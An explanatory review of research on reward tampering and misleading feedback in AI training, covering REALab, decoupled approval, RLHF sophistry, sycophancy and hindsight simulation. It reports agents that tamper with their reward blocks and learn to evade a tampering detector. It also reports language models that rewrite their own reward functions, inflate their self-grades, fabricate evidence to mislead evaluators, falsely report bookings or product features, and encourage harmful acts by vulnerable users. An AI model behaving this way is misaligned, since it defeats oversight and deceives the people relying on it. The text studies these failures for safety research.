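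They also tested the policy gradient version in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the corruptions were larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80% as much reward as the agent that supplied the approval. Decoupled training succeeded in every world, while ordinary training on approval succeeded in 35%.

### Ratings stored in movable blocks

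Small worlds with a separate entry for each state differ greatly from the neural networks that developers use, so the same group built REALab as a harder test. In this simulated 3D environment, each rating is stored as the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block spoils the next reading, and moving the other shifts all later readings.

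In the main task, Unlock Door, an agent earns 1 for each small apple it collects in a large room. If it stands on a sensor, a door opens to a second room with a large apple worth 10. Taking that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The blocks have no part in the task.

The ratings came from a trained network, not from people. The researchers first trained the network on a version of the task with secure rewards, which no block could affect. The approval signal was the network's estimate of each action's value minus the average over all actions. This simulated rater had learned the task well but was not built to mark tampering down. An episode counted as tampering if the received rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10. Each result is the average of two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes.

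| Agent | Rated action | Plans for later rewards? | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Executed | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Executed | No | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | Separate query | No | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Separate query | No | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Executed | No | 18% | 13.4 |
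| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Separate query | No | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | Executed | Yes | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Its tampering rate varied by 20% between runs, so 78% is a rough figure. The other agents' rates varied by less than 3%, well below the differences that decoupling made.

The agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain from doing so. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish deliberate tampering from a failure to leave the blocks alone, so 6% is probably about the rate of accidents in this task. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched that rate, but the decoupled Q-learning agent did not. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when an agent uses a neural network instead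 of a separate estimate for each state.

### How much of the improvement came from decoupling?

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from standard training to approval cut the tampering rate from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling with its correction cut it to 12%. In the first step, the agent both received approval instead of rewards and stopped planning for later ratings, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

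The agents' behaviour suggests why short-sightedness matters. A standard agent will cross the room to reach the blocks because of the ratings it can earn afterwards. An agent that optimises only for the next rating won't. It gathers apples as intended, but if its route brings it next to a block, it picks the block up or throws it before going back to the apples, whereas the decoupled agents walk past the blocks.

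This also explains why decoupling hardly changed the return of the policy gradient agent. It rose from 13.4 to 13.7, a smaller change than the variation between runs. Throwing a block takes an apple-gatherer very little time. In other settings, the tampering itself may be harmful. An assistant that did excellent work but occasionally rewrote its own records would still be a serious problem.

How much protection short-sightedness gives depends on where the opportunities to tamper are. Kumar and colleagues had to tune the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents never discovered that they could tamper when the blocks were too far away. The exact rates in the table therefore reflect the layout of the room as well as the algorithms. The protection also depends on how much an agent can do in a single action. One step in REALab moves the agent slightly, whereas an assistant might,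 in one action, instruct another program to reorganise the user's accounts. An action that large could include a whole sequence of tampering, and an agent that looked only one action ahead would still gain from it. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve such large actions, because people find them easier to judge than small movements, and see this as a reason for decoupling.

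Decoupling made little difference to tampering in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others. Agents with standard training tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3%, whether or not their ratings were decoupled. The researchers had trained the simulated rater to avoid tampering, so its ratings already discouraged it. When they used a rater without that training, tampering was again common. Decoupling is most useful against tampering that the rater doesn't recognise.

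### A detector that the agent learned to evade

The more obvious defence is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the probability of tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward based on that probability and ended the episode when it passed 50%. When they tested the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering.

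An agent that did train against the detector eventually found a form of tampering that the detector missed. It tampered in 84% of its episodes, slightly more than the standard agent, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Its return was 1.2. The detector's excellent results on the first agent did not predict this, because that agent had never gained anything by evading it.

When the rewards were secure, the same detector reduced accidental disturbances from 6% of episodes to 2%, presumably because the agent had no reason to look for a way around it. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside a training method that doesn't reward the tampering the detector misses. They also suggest keeping a detector out of training and using it only to decide whether to release a system, although an agent might still have learned to evade other checks used in its training.

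### How far do the assumptions hold?

REALab is an easy test for decoupled approval in one respect, because it leaves out the lasting, action-specific influence on ratings that would damage the method most. According to Kumar and colleagues, the blocks can change the current rating or shift all later ratings by a constant, but they can't permanently raise the ratings of particular actions. Uesato and colleagues do say that REALab doesn't exactly satisfy their assumption of additive corruption, and their agents did well anyway.

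Approval ratings remain useful after a constant shift, since only the differences between them matter. Other kinds of damage can hurt learning, as another experiment showed with agents that learn by copying a demonstrator. In that experiment, the blocks stored the number of the action that the demonstrator would take. Random movements often knocked a block out of place for the rest of an episode, which shifted the number so that it referred to the wrong action. The copying agents then earned only a quarter to a half of their usual return.

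Decoupled approval also does not correct mistakes in the user's approval. If a user wrongly believes that deleting the airline's emails is a good way to tidy the inbox, the assistant will learn to delete them, with or without decoupling. The simulated rater had been trained extensively on the task and could estimate the value of any action, whereas a person would often have to guess.

A person could not have supplied this many ratings either. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps with a rating at each one, which would take more than three years without a break at one rating per second. Uesato and colleagues point out that related methods have learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so far less feedback might be enough, but they did not try to reduce the amount.

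Finally, the theory covers only what training rewards. The proof that the Q-learning version converges treats each state separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so what it learns in one situation changes its behaviour in others. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained under careful checks would still tamper once it met a situation without them. Kumar and colleagues add that a system could receive accurate feedback throughout training and then behave quite differently in deployment, if true and corrupt feedback differ only there.

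Some evidence from language models supports this concern. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models did this in less than 1% of cases, and neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review also notes that the series of tasks was artificial and that such conditions may not arise naturally. If the finding carries over to ordinary training, a model could still tamper occasionally even if its developer removed every reward for tampering, because it had learned easier exploits such as flattering the rater.

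### Language models

Tests on language models have used methods similar to decoupled approval, but not decoupled approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues combined approval with short-sighted training in MONA but had the overseer rate the executed action. They describe decoupled approval as having a similar aim but stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces their experiment with a simulated grid of blocks and a camera, with no language model, and adds approval that a model has learned.

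The closest experiment separates a model's reward from the grade it gives its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. After each answer, the model graded itself between 0 and 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. A third condition had no grades.

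When Llama's own grade was the reward, it soon graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grades, quality was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and 0.55 when they didn't. That 0.55 seems to be overconfidence the models had from the start. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, inflation was near zero or negative when grades didn't determine the reward.

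The cancellation in Uesato and colleagues' proof helps to explain the improvement. Once the reward no longer depends on the grade, high and low grades receive the same average reward, so training does not directly favor either. But no action of the model could change the external score, so the experiment shows the value of a secure reward without testing what happens when the model can influence all the available feedback. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to affect whether people deploy it.

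A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. A language model working on a computer could propose two commands at each step, a program would run one of them, and a rater would score the other. The commands would have to be able to affect the rater, for example by changing files that the rater consults. The test could also include self-aggrandizing actions, such as leaving a note in a file that gives the rater reasons to approve of one particular kind of command. REALab could not represent such actions because its blocks can only change a number.

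## Can an answer still sway the person who only reads it?

A person has to read an answer to rate it, and a well-written answer can mislead them even if it is discarded afterwards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that standard RLHF made two models hardly any better at answering questions or writing programs, but the share of wrong answers that human checkers accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Nobody put the answers to any use, so only their content could have swayed the checkers.

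### Ranking answers that nobody receives

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected ratings for InstructGPT. The company used a screening test to select about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking produces comparisons quickly, since four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36.

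The contractors ranked the answers without the customer who had written the prompt, so they had to infer what that customer wanted. The researchers acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have inferred wrongly. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, helpfulness came first during training. The researchers asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

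The rankings trained a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The model predicts that a rater will prefer y to another answer y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives two answers with equal rewards a 50% chance each of winning a comparison, and it gives an answer whose reward is 1 higher a 73% chance. No person rated the answers that InstructGPT wrote during reinforcement learning.

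Laboratories still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms. These comparisons can be hard. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of Apple's preference data, usually because the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure.

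Some developers hire no new raters. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), an existing open reward model scores every answer in the RLHF stage. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, but the developers did not train on the comparisons. An answer can't persuade anyone during such training, but a reward model rewards whatever swayed the people or models whose judgements it learned from, and it may misjudge kinds of answer that were missing from its data.

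### Why persuasion doesn't cancel

The proof for decoupled approval doesn't cover persuasive wording. In that proof, the offset c(s′) cancels because it is independent of the query action k. Persuasive wording is part of the query and changes the rater's own answer, δ(s, k). Suppose that

δ(s, k) = q(s, k) + b(s, k),

where q is the rating that a fully informed person would give and b is the extra rating that the wording wins. The average update then includes the term

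E[b(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)],

which is generally not zero, because b and the gradient depend on the same query.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a train and fails. It can report the failure, which an informed rater would score 1, or describe a successful booking in cheerful detail, which an informed rater would score 0. A rater who can't check the booking scores the false report two points too high, giving it a 2 against 1 for the true report, so training favours the false one. This happens whichever report the assistant actually sends, and even if it sends neither.

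The rater in this example has been misled about what already happened. A rater can also misjudge an honest proposal by predicting its results wrongly, which is a different problem.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn to mislead people when nobody intends it, a behavior they call U-Sophistry. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, through special prompts, training data or rewards.

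Their first task used multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and one of ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The students could write and run their own tests.

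Each evaluator judged a mix of outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions. The researchers took the correct answers to the questions from people who had worked without a time limit. They counted a program as correct if it passed every official test for its problem (34 on average).

The experiments used three training rewards, two for the questions and one for the programs. For the questions, one reward model learned from the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors submit prompts and vote between two models' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. Using two simple tests imitated the evaluators, who had written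 an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

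Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate in the last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the higher rate after training can't be due to the model failing on different problems. The error rate counts "unsure" as a rejection, which makes some cautious evaluators look wrong. Even so, 58.5% is worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

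The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. On the questions they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs they spent slightly longer with the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

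On the questions, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained version's included plausible statistics and quotations. The trained version's arguments also consistently supported the answer it chose, whereas the untrained version's might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. The programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

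That training did not directly use human judgements of programs. The two simple tests were enough because they caught much the same mistakes as the evaluators did. Training against a weak check removes only the mistakes that the check catches. A model can therefore come to mislead its readers without planning to and without any feedback from them.

### Training with a correct reward

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models with a reward that was always right. A model earned the reward only if it chose the correct answer to a question or wrote a program that passed all the official tests. The researchers repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 problems. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

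This suggests that flaws in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the damage. But on the questions, the correct reward also differed from the original by ignoring the model's arguments, so training didn't push the model to make them persuasive. The evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a rater always knew the right answer but also judged the arguments.

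A correct reward is also unavailable for most of what people ask of an assistant, such as advice or a letter to a landlord.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

An answer can also win a rater's approval by agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises evidence that models partly learn this from raters, who in existing datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A rater who doesn't share those views may still prefer such an answer because agreement seems kinder.

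Many raters may also start with no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. The wording of an answer is one such cue.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training enlarges a bias of this kind. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If every agreeing answer earns g more reward than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg).

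Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5. If raters instead preferred correction in 60% of comparisons, training at β = 5 would reduce agreement to 3%.

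In practice, agreeing answers earn a range of rewards, and so do corrections. When training is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more on average. They can earn less on average even if most raters prefer them on most pairs. If 55% of raters favour agreement on nine pairs but only 5% do on a tenth, the average log-odds favour correction, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones. When training is strong, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few very highly rated flattering answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average.

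Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts, they generated 64 answers that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. RLHF with these reward models therefore discourages agreement with many false beliefs but encourages it with a large minority.

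### When the person who receives the answer rates it

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, while a hired rater may recognize the mistake. They did not test this, but companies have trained models on ratings from the people who received the answers.

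One example comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained chatbots to maximise the prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. A small weight on the predicted reactions raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%.

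The gain came with lower helpfulness and safety scores, and the most visible change in the replies was a more positive, bubbly tone. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues also warn that too much weight on the reactions can teach a model to repeat phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often add a heart when a conversation ends well, so a model can collect hearts with a warm goodbye without having helped anyone.

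The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 also used ratings from recipients. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users in its trial had responded well. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users' clicks helped train the model and users' approval helped justify the launch, so replies that pleased people in the moment could get through both steps.

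Recipients also reveal things about themselves, and Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would use this information. Their simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. In one version, only 2% of the users rated encouragement highly, and background notes implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result held even when the notes identified the vulnerable users in some other way. The model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training, because the tests rarely contained the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

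Each of these conversations consisted of a single reply, which the simulated user rated before acting on it, so the rating was a response to the content of the encouragement. Delivering the reply mattered because it made the vulnerable person the rater.

Williams and colleagues expect hired annotators to be harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can reward only tactics that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as they did for part of HH-RLHF, because their messages can reveal something about them.

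### Differences other than delivery

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that withholding answers made the hired raters safer. Wen's evaluators were real people who were paid for accuracy and spent minutes on each factual question. The simulated users were language models prompted to react as certain people might, and they rated personal advice. Meta's and OpenAI's users were real, but they clicked without pay, instructions or any reason to check anything. OpenAI had also changed how GPT-4o used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of that update's flattery came from the clicks.

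Williams and colleagues argue that Wen's figures probably understate the effect of training on user feedback, since hired raters are harder to target than users. This is plausible for personal advice, but on a question of fact the user may know more than a hired rater. Someone who asked for a train booking, for example, will find out at the station whether it exists.

A cleaner experiment would show the same replies to the people who asked for them and to strangers, and pay both groups the same way. It could also hide the askers' personal details from the model in half the cases, to separate the effect of being the recipient from the effect of the model knowing about them. It could not separate receiving a chat reply from reading it, because someone who reads the answer to their own question has received it. For actions such as sending an email or booking a train, the experiment could vary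 whether the action is carried out independently of whether someone reads it.

### More time

Developers can give raters more time to look for mistakes. The instructions in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encourage annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports, and the developers flag and resample any pair rated in under three minutes.

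Extra time helps raters only if they have something to check. They are more likely to notice that an argument contradicts itself, but if they can't see the booking system, rereading a false report of success won't reveal that it is false. In Wen's experiment, a model trained with a reward model that had learned from untimed judgements still misled people who had only three minutes. Careful ratings during training therefore don't necessarily protect hurried readers afterwards, though the result doesn't show that patient evaluators would have been misled by the same arguments.

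### Independent evidence

Evidence from outside the answer addresses the problem more directly, because raters can check the answer's claims against something the model did not write. But they need the time and skill to use it. Wen's evaluators had such evidence and still made more errors. They could consult the passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the trained model sometimes picked out fragments that seemed to support a wrong answer. The students could run the programs, but only on tests they had thought of themselves.

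The information raters use to judge answers also has to be independent of the model. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see the candidate answers beside notes retrieved from reference sources, which can help them spot false claims. They also see an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model under training. If that analysis misstates the request in a way that favors the answers, the annotators may judge them against the wrong standard.

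### Help from other models

Another model can help the rater by criticising an answer, arguing against it in a debate, dividing the task into smaller parts or writing test cases. Wen and colleagues list all of these and note that researchers had tested few of them on subtle, misleading errors. A critique is also text the rater reads, so a persuasive but mistaken one could mislead them too. Test cases have an advantage because the rater can run them and see the result without trusting an argument.

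A second model can also screen the ratings. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the simulated booking service, this stopped the assistant from learning to report false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model was worse at detecting this. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

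Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

### Correcting for known biases

Developers often check whether raters agree with one another or with the developers. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Developers can find careless raters this way. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But a persuasive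 answer may mislead consistent raters in the same way, so that they agree on the wrong verdict. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar point about biases from shared working conditions.

If developers know which feature of an answer sways raters, they can subtract its effect from the reward. *Rufus-Air* penalises length in this way. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that keeps training from making such agreement more common. In the example where raters preferred agreement in 60% of comparisons, the penalty would be 0.41, the same as the reward gap. To apply it, developers need a program that recognises agreement, including agreement that an answer only implies. A model trained against that program may learn to flatter in ways the program misses, much as the agent in REALab learned to tamper without triggering its detector.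 Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Developers have made recent models less sycophantic, but a model can also be too harsh. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

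## Can raters judge an action without seeing its consequences?

A rater who doubts that the assistant has booked a train can check the booking system. But if the assistant proposes a holiday that nobody takes, the rater has no outcome to check and must predict how the holiday would have gone. Much of what the rater knows about the holiday may come from the assistant, so a rosy description can lead the rater to give a bad proposal a good rating.

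In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters simulated consequences, and the chatbots they trained gave more honest advice. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues kept consequences out of the ratings, and their agent began to cheat again when they let consequences back in. Although these remedies seem contradictory, the results are compatible if ratings made with hindsight need two safeguards. The system must not control the rater's evidence about the outcome, and the outcomes that score well must be ones the developer wants.

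### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide an encounter into a conversation with the assistant and a later period in which the user acts on the advice. What matters to the user is the utility of the later period,

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, r is how good that is for the user, and γ is again the discount.

When the conversation ends, the user is in a state of mind z, which includes everything the assistant has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the utility this user can expect if the world is really in state s. The user doesn't know s and has to rely on beliefs b(s | z), so a rating at this point reflects the foresight value:

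V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z).

The hindsight value takes s from a world model instead, meaning a model that simulates what happens next. If w is the information the world model has, then

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w).

The state of mind z still appears in the hindsight value because it determines what the user does. A customer who wrongly believes that a television has a sharp screen will buy it in the simulation too, but the simulated customer then finds out what the screen is like.

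### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise people who were shopping, picking a restaurant or choosing an online course. Each case offered three options, each with a price and eight features. Customers had to ask the chatbot about the features, which it could see, although some were listed as "not specified". The customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

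The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, rated the chatbots and simulated the outcomes. In each comparison, a simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and judged which store gave better service. Some chatbots learned from judgments made right after the conversation, and others from judgments made after the customer found out how the purchase had turned out. Customers received limited information about the outcome under "partial hindsight" and all of it under "oracle hindsight". Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

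The researchers also calculated a true utility, which they did not use in training. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

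As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Partial hindsight gave lower average satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). With a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model, true utility was −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for partial hindsight. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

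In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues examined what the chatbots claimed about the cheapest product, which would please the customer most if it had the right feature. After training on immediate satisfaction, the rate at which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the feature was missing. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had largely stopped reporting its beliefs, rather than become confused about the products.

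### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

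| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

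The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the purchases were imaginary. Real people took part in the tests of the finished chatbots, but a language model produced all the ratings used in training. To check those ratings, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's every time, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

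Partial hindsight also let the chatbots mislead by omission. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome would not have revealed the cheaper option.

### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

A simulator can make mistakes without rewarding a chatbot for lying. Suppose a cheap television lacks 8K resolution, a more expensive one has it, and the simulator is wrong about each television 20% of the time, at random. The simulated outcome is good 80% of the time if the chatbot tells the truth and the customer buys the expensive television, but only 20% of the time if the chatbot lies and the customer buys the cheap one. Leaving price aside, honesty still leads to more good outcomes if the simulator is wrong 40% of the time,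 at 60% compared with 40% for lying. A customer who rates the conversation before seeing the television will be as pleased with the lie as with the truth, or may prefer the lie because the television is cheaper.

This works only if the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulation. A world model given the claim "Option B has 8K resolution" might simulate a customer enjoying the sharp picture. Liang and colleagues point out that developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

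The argument also requires the simulator's errors to be unrelated to the products the chatbot can recommend. If the simulator always shows one brand with features it lacks, the chatbot will score well by recommending that brand. It learns to exploit an existing error, even though it gains nothing by distorting the evidence itself. Random errors are less harmful because they favour no product, much as a uniform bonus favours no action under decoupled approval.

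To test how much the simulator's accuracy matters, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the model they were training. True utility was 0.12 with Llama-2-7B as the simulator, 0.18 with the large simulator, and −0.71 with immediate ratings. Even a weak simulator therefore recovered most of the improvement on this task, which mainly required simulating whether a product had a feature.

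Many decisions have longer consequences, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 10. Stopping after ten steps could then cause an error of at most 3.1, and stopping after fifty an error of at most 0.05. The bound doesn't include mistakes in the simulation itself, which may grow with every step.

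Hindsight doesn't stop the chatbot's words from influencing the rater either. The rater sees the conversation alongside the outcome, so charm or flattery can still raise the rating. Hindsight mainly helps when the outcome contradicts something the chatbot said.

### Approval without outcomes

Unlike a shopping chatbot that gives one piece of advice at a time, an agent that takes many actions can use an early one to make later ones score better, even if no single action looks wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant to prevent it without anyone having to recognise it.

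An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state s_t chooses its action a_t to maximise

r(s_t, a_t) + γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …

MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number from the rater, so the agent maximises

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the rater's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent carries out its actions, but the rater isn't allowed to use the results, so they are in the same position as someone judging an unexecuted action. The agent can still follow a long plan, as long as each step looks useful to the rater.

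### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In each comparison, both agents received the same ratings, and the only difference was whether an action got credit for later rewards.

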